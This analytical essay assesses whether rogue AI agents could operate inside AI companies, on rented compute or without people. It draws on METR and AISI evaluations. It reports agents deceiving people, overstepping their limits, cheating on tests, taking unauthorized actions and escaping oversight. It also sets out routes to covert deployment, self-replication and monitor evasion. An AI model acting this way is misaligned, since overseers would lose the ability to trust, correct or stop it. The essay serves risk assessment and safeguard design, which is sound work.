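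RentAHuman attracted far more workers than jobs. By its own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But the reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office that drew 30 applicants but still had not been done. Landes also reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 members. Most of this evidence dates from the site's first weeks. The company has since begun larger trials, including a laundromat with an AI manager, according to its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, which gives no results.

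Errands like these would do little to keep an AI system running. A stranger hired through a website can collect a parcel or take a photograph but can't walk into a data center and replace a GPU, because the owner decides who enters. But an agent that rents compute doesn't have to send anyone, since the provider's technicians repair the machine as they would for any customer. The most important unwitting helpers for AI development are therefore the regular employees of suppliers.

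### Three cases

The next table gives estimates for an agent in three situations. "Modest compute" means anything from one server to about a thousand chips.

| Situation | Within days | Within months | Within years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an AI company whose staff do their normal jobs | Start a few agents that nobody approved | Run unapproved experiments and influence the training of the next model; the company would probably find a large operation | Influence several generations of models, if nobody investigates |
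| Outside any company, on modest rented compute | Run copies of itself, if it has money and an account | Earn some money and adapt existing models, but probably lose accounts | Perhaps survive at small scale, without training a frontier model |
| No human cooperation at all | Run until the power or cooling fails | Almost certainly stop | Nothing |

### Inside a company

An agent inside a company is in the easiest position because the staff already do what it can't, for their employer's purposes. The agent only has to divert a little of what their work produces.

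METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, examined whether the conditions existed for a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

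METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. If an agent made a small unauthorized deployment in early 2026, the most likely reason was therefore probably that it was trying to complete its assignment rather than planning to escape.

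Agents were also limited by skill. They finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to anticipate an opponent. An agent would need all three to hide from investigators.

METR also tested the monitoring at Anthropic, where one of its researchers worked for several weeks and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have detected this almost immediately, and companies can read most of what current models write while they reason. METR concluded that getting past the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. This protection depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

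The estimate for the first days is the firmest because METR had unusually good access. But several newer models have come out since, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describe incidents in 2026 in which agents took unauthorized actions on the internet during safety tests.

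How much an agent could do over months depends mostly on how closely people check its work. Running many extra copies of itself would use chips that other teams want, and somebody would eventually ask where the capacity had gone. Influencing an approved project would attract less attention. An agent that helps prepare training data and drafts the report on the finished model could affect its successor without using extra chips. The company's leaders would sign off on the training run, but they would not catch the problem if their review was weak.

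Over years, the same influence could extend through several generations of models and into data centers the company builds for its own purposes. No evidence yet covers a period that long. The estimate assumes that nobody investigates seriously in that time, even though outside evaluators, rival teams and the agents' own mistakes would all create opportunities to investigate.

### On rented compute

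An agent outside any company has no staff to do its physical work, but it can rent machines that other people maintain. METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently from humans and can evade attempts to shut them down.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures some of the necessary skills with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute and staying there. The tasks include passing an identity check for a financial service and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that on 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

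In AISI's tests, models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep their access. A real attempt would have to get through all of these stages in order without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13 percent of the time, before counting the risk of detection. AISI stresses that the tests are simplified, and it judged in the same report that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the scores are better evidence of rapid improvement than of what agents can do today.

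Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested how well models could keep copies of themselves running. It found that the main obstacles were retaining context and making decisions as a group of agents. The café and the store also failed for lack of memory, even though their owners were friendly and no one was trying to close them down.

In November 2025, METR judged rogue replication "very unlikely" for OpenAI's models over the following six months. It based the forecast on the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR's pessimistic projection for April 2026 was about 13.5 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too little for an agent that had to evade fraud investigators and the police. It added that agents usually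 do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks.

The period covered by that forecast has ended, and the measure behind it has become hard to use. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the attempts with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. The first is within the November projection and the other two are far above it, so the result can't show whether the projection held.

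In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Any estimate of what an agent could do on its own can therefore go out of date within months.

Renting a server with eight chips at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $14,400 for a 30-day month, and a large model may need several such servers. The café's first-month sales, before subtracting the cost of bread, would have paid for about 12 days of one server. An agent might earn more from online work, which needs no ovens or staff, but it would compete with every legitimate company that sells work done by the same models.

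Whether a group of such agents could grow depends on how long each copy survives. Let *m* be a copy's monthly profit after paying for its server, *L* the number of months before somebody shuts it down, and *k* the cost of starting another copy. On average, each copy then pays for *n* new ones:

*n* = *mL* / *k*

The group grows if *n* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, a copy might earn $18,000 a month and have $3,600 left after paying for one server. If a new copy needs a month's rent in advance and providers close each account after three months, *n* is 0.75 and the group shrinks. If they close each account after six months, *n* is 1.5 and the group grows. Finding and closing accounts faster can therefore be enough to stop growth, even if no single search finds every copy. Theft would raise an agent's profit, but it would also give banks, providers and the police a reason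 to look for it.

Even a group of agents that survived for years couldn't train a frontier model. A run that occupies 500,000 chips for three months would take 125 years on a thousand chips, which would cost about $22 million a year to rent. The agents could adapt existing models and switch to better ones when developers released them for download. Their abilities could improve this way, but only because people elsewhere kept paying for the training.

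The limit on training is the most certain part of this estimate because it rests on simple arithmetic. How long an agent could survive is much less certain, because no public test has covered a whole attempt under real conditions and the partial tests are old.

### Without any cooperation

"No human cooperation" could mean that people refuse to help or that they are absent. The agent would last longer if people were absent, because data center staff who know about an agent and refuse to help it can cut the power to its machines within minutes.

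If people were absent, the machines would lose electricity long before they ran out of spare chips, which might last from a month to a couple of years. Power plants need fuel and staff, and a grid operator has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, so the grid would probably fail within days. Backup generators would then run until their diesel was gone, typically a few more days at most. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could keep some servers running for longer, until a pump failed or dust blocked the cooling.

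A digital agent could keep running longer without people by shutting down most of the servers and keeping them as spares, but it could not make a new electrical transformer or chip. A robot that could swap cables would help only until it broke. To last for years, the agent would need robots that could maintain and eventually build power plants, chip factories and more robots.

Of the three estimates, this is the most certain in the long run, but the exact number of days is a guess because nobody has tested leaving a large AI data center unattended.

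### Is dependence on people a safeguard?

Some people find this dependence reassuring. Every agent runs on machines that somebody owns, in a building where somebody can turn off the power, and software skills cannot restart a server that has no electricity. An agent that relies on technicians and power companies also has a reason to keep them working, because badly harming the economy would endanger the agent itself.

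Others reply that people can stop only what they know about. A technician who replaces a failed part sees the same fault and repair ticket whoever is using the chip, and the power company sees a customer who pays on time. Semafor notes that AI safety activists have long warned that an agent without a body could pay people to act for it. Luna is a mild example of how this could work, since some applicants for its jobs didn't know they were talking to an AI.

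An agent may rely on many people without any of them becoming suspicious. If 100 people each had an independent 1 percent chance of noticing something wrong, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would notice (1 − 0.99^100). But the chances aren't independent. If everyone sees only an ordinary order or repair, adding another 100 people hardly makes detection more likely. One person who can see how the chips are being used is more useful for detection than all of them.

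The person who knows also has to be able to act. The technician could unplug the server but has no reason to. The reviewer of OpenAI's escaped agent in September had good reason to act, but the run still continued for two and a half hours. A cloud provider's security team may both know and be able to act, at least on the provider's own machines.

An agent's chances also depend on how much hardware it needs. An agent that needs only one server can look for another provider whenever it loses an account. One careless seller is enough, so stopping the agent requires nearly all sellers to cooperate. An agent that needs half a million chips can turn to only a handful of companies, each of which would notice that much capacity was missing. Consistent with this, METR found that a small rogue deployment was plausible but that a large one could not have withstood a determined response.

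Dependence on people is a strong safeguard against a large operation by a digital agent, but a weak one against a small operation. A small operation could do harm, for instance by stealing money or attacking computer systems, but it could not carry on frontier AI development, which needs far more chips, power and new construction.

The hardest case is an agent inside a company, because it doesn't need an operation of its own. It can use the company's chips for work that people have approved, and stopping it may mean stopping everything else that runs on the same model. This becomes more disruptive as the company hands over more of its work. Staff who can still do the research without agents could keep working through a month's pause, but a company whose staff have forgotten how may hesitate even when it has good evidence that something is wrong, although its technicians could cut the power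 at any time.

People's ability to stop work would be more useful if they knew whom they were working for. A marketplace or cloud provider could require every agent to have a named owner and tell workers who that owner is. US rules on cloud customers don't yet require this. Disclosure would not stop an agent that used a stolen or borrowed identity, but it would give honest workers and suppliers somebody to call when an order looked strange.
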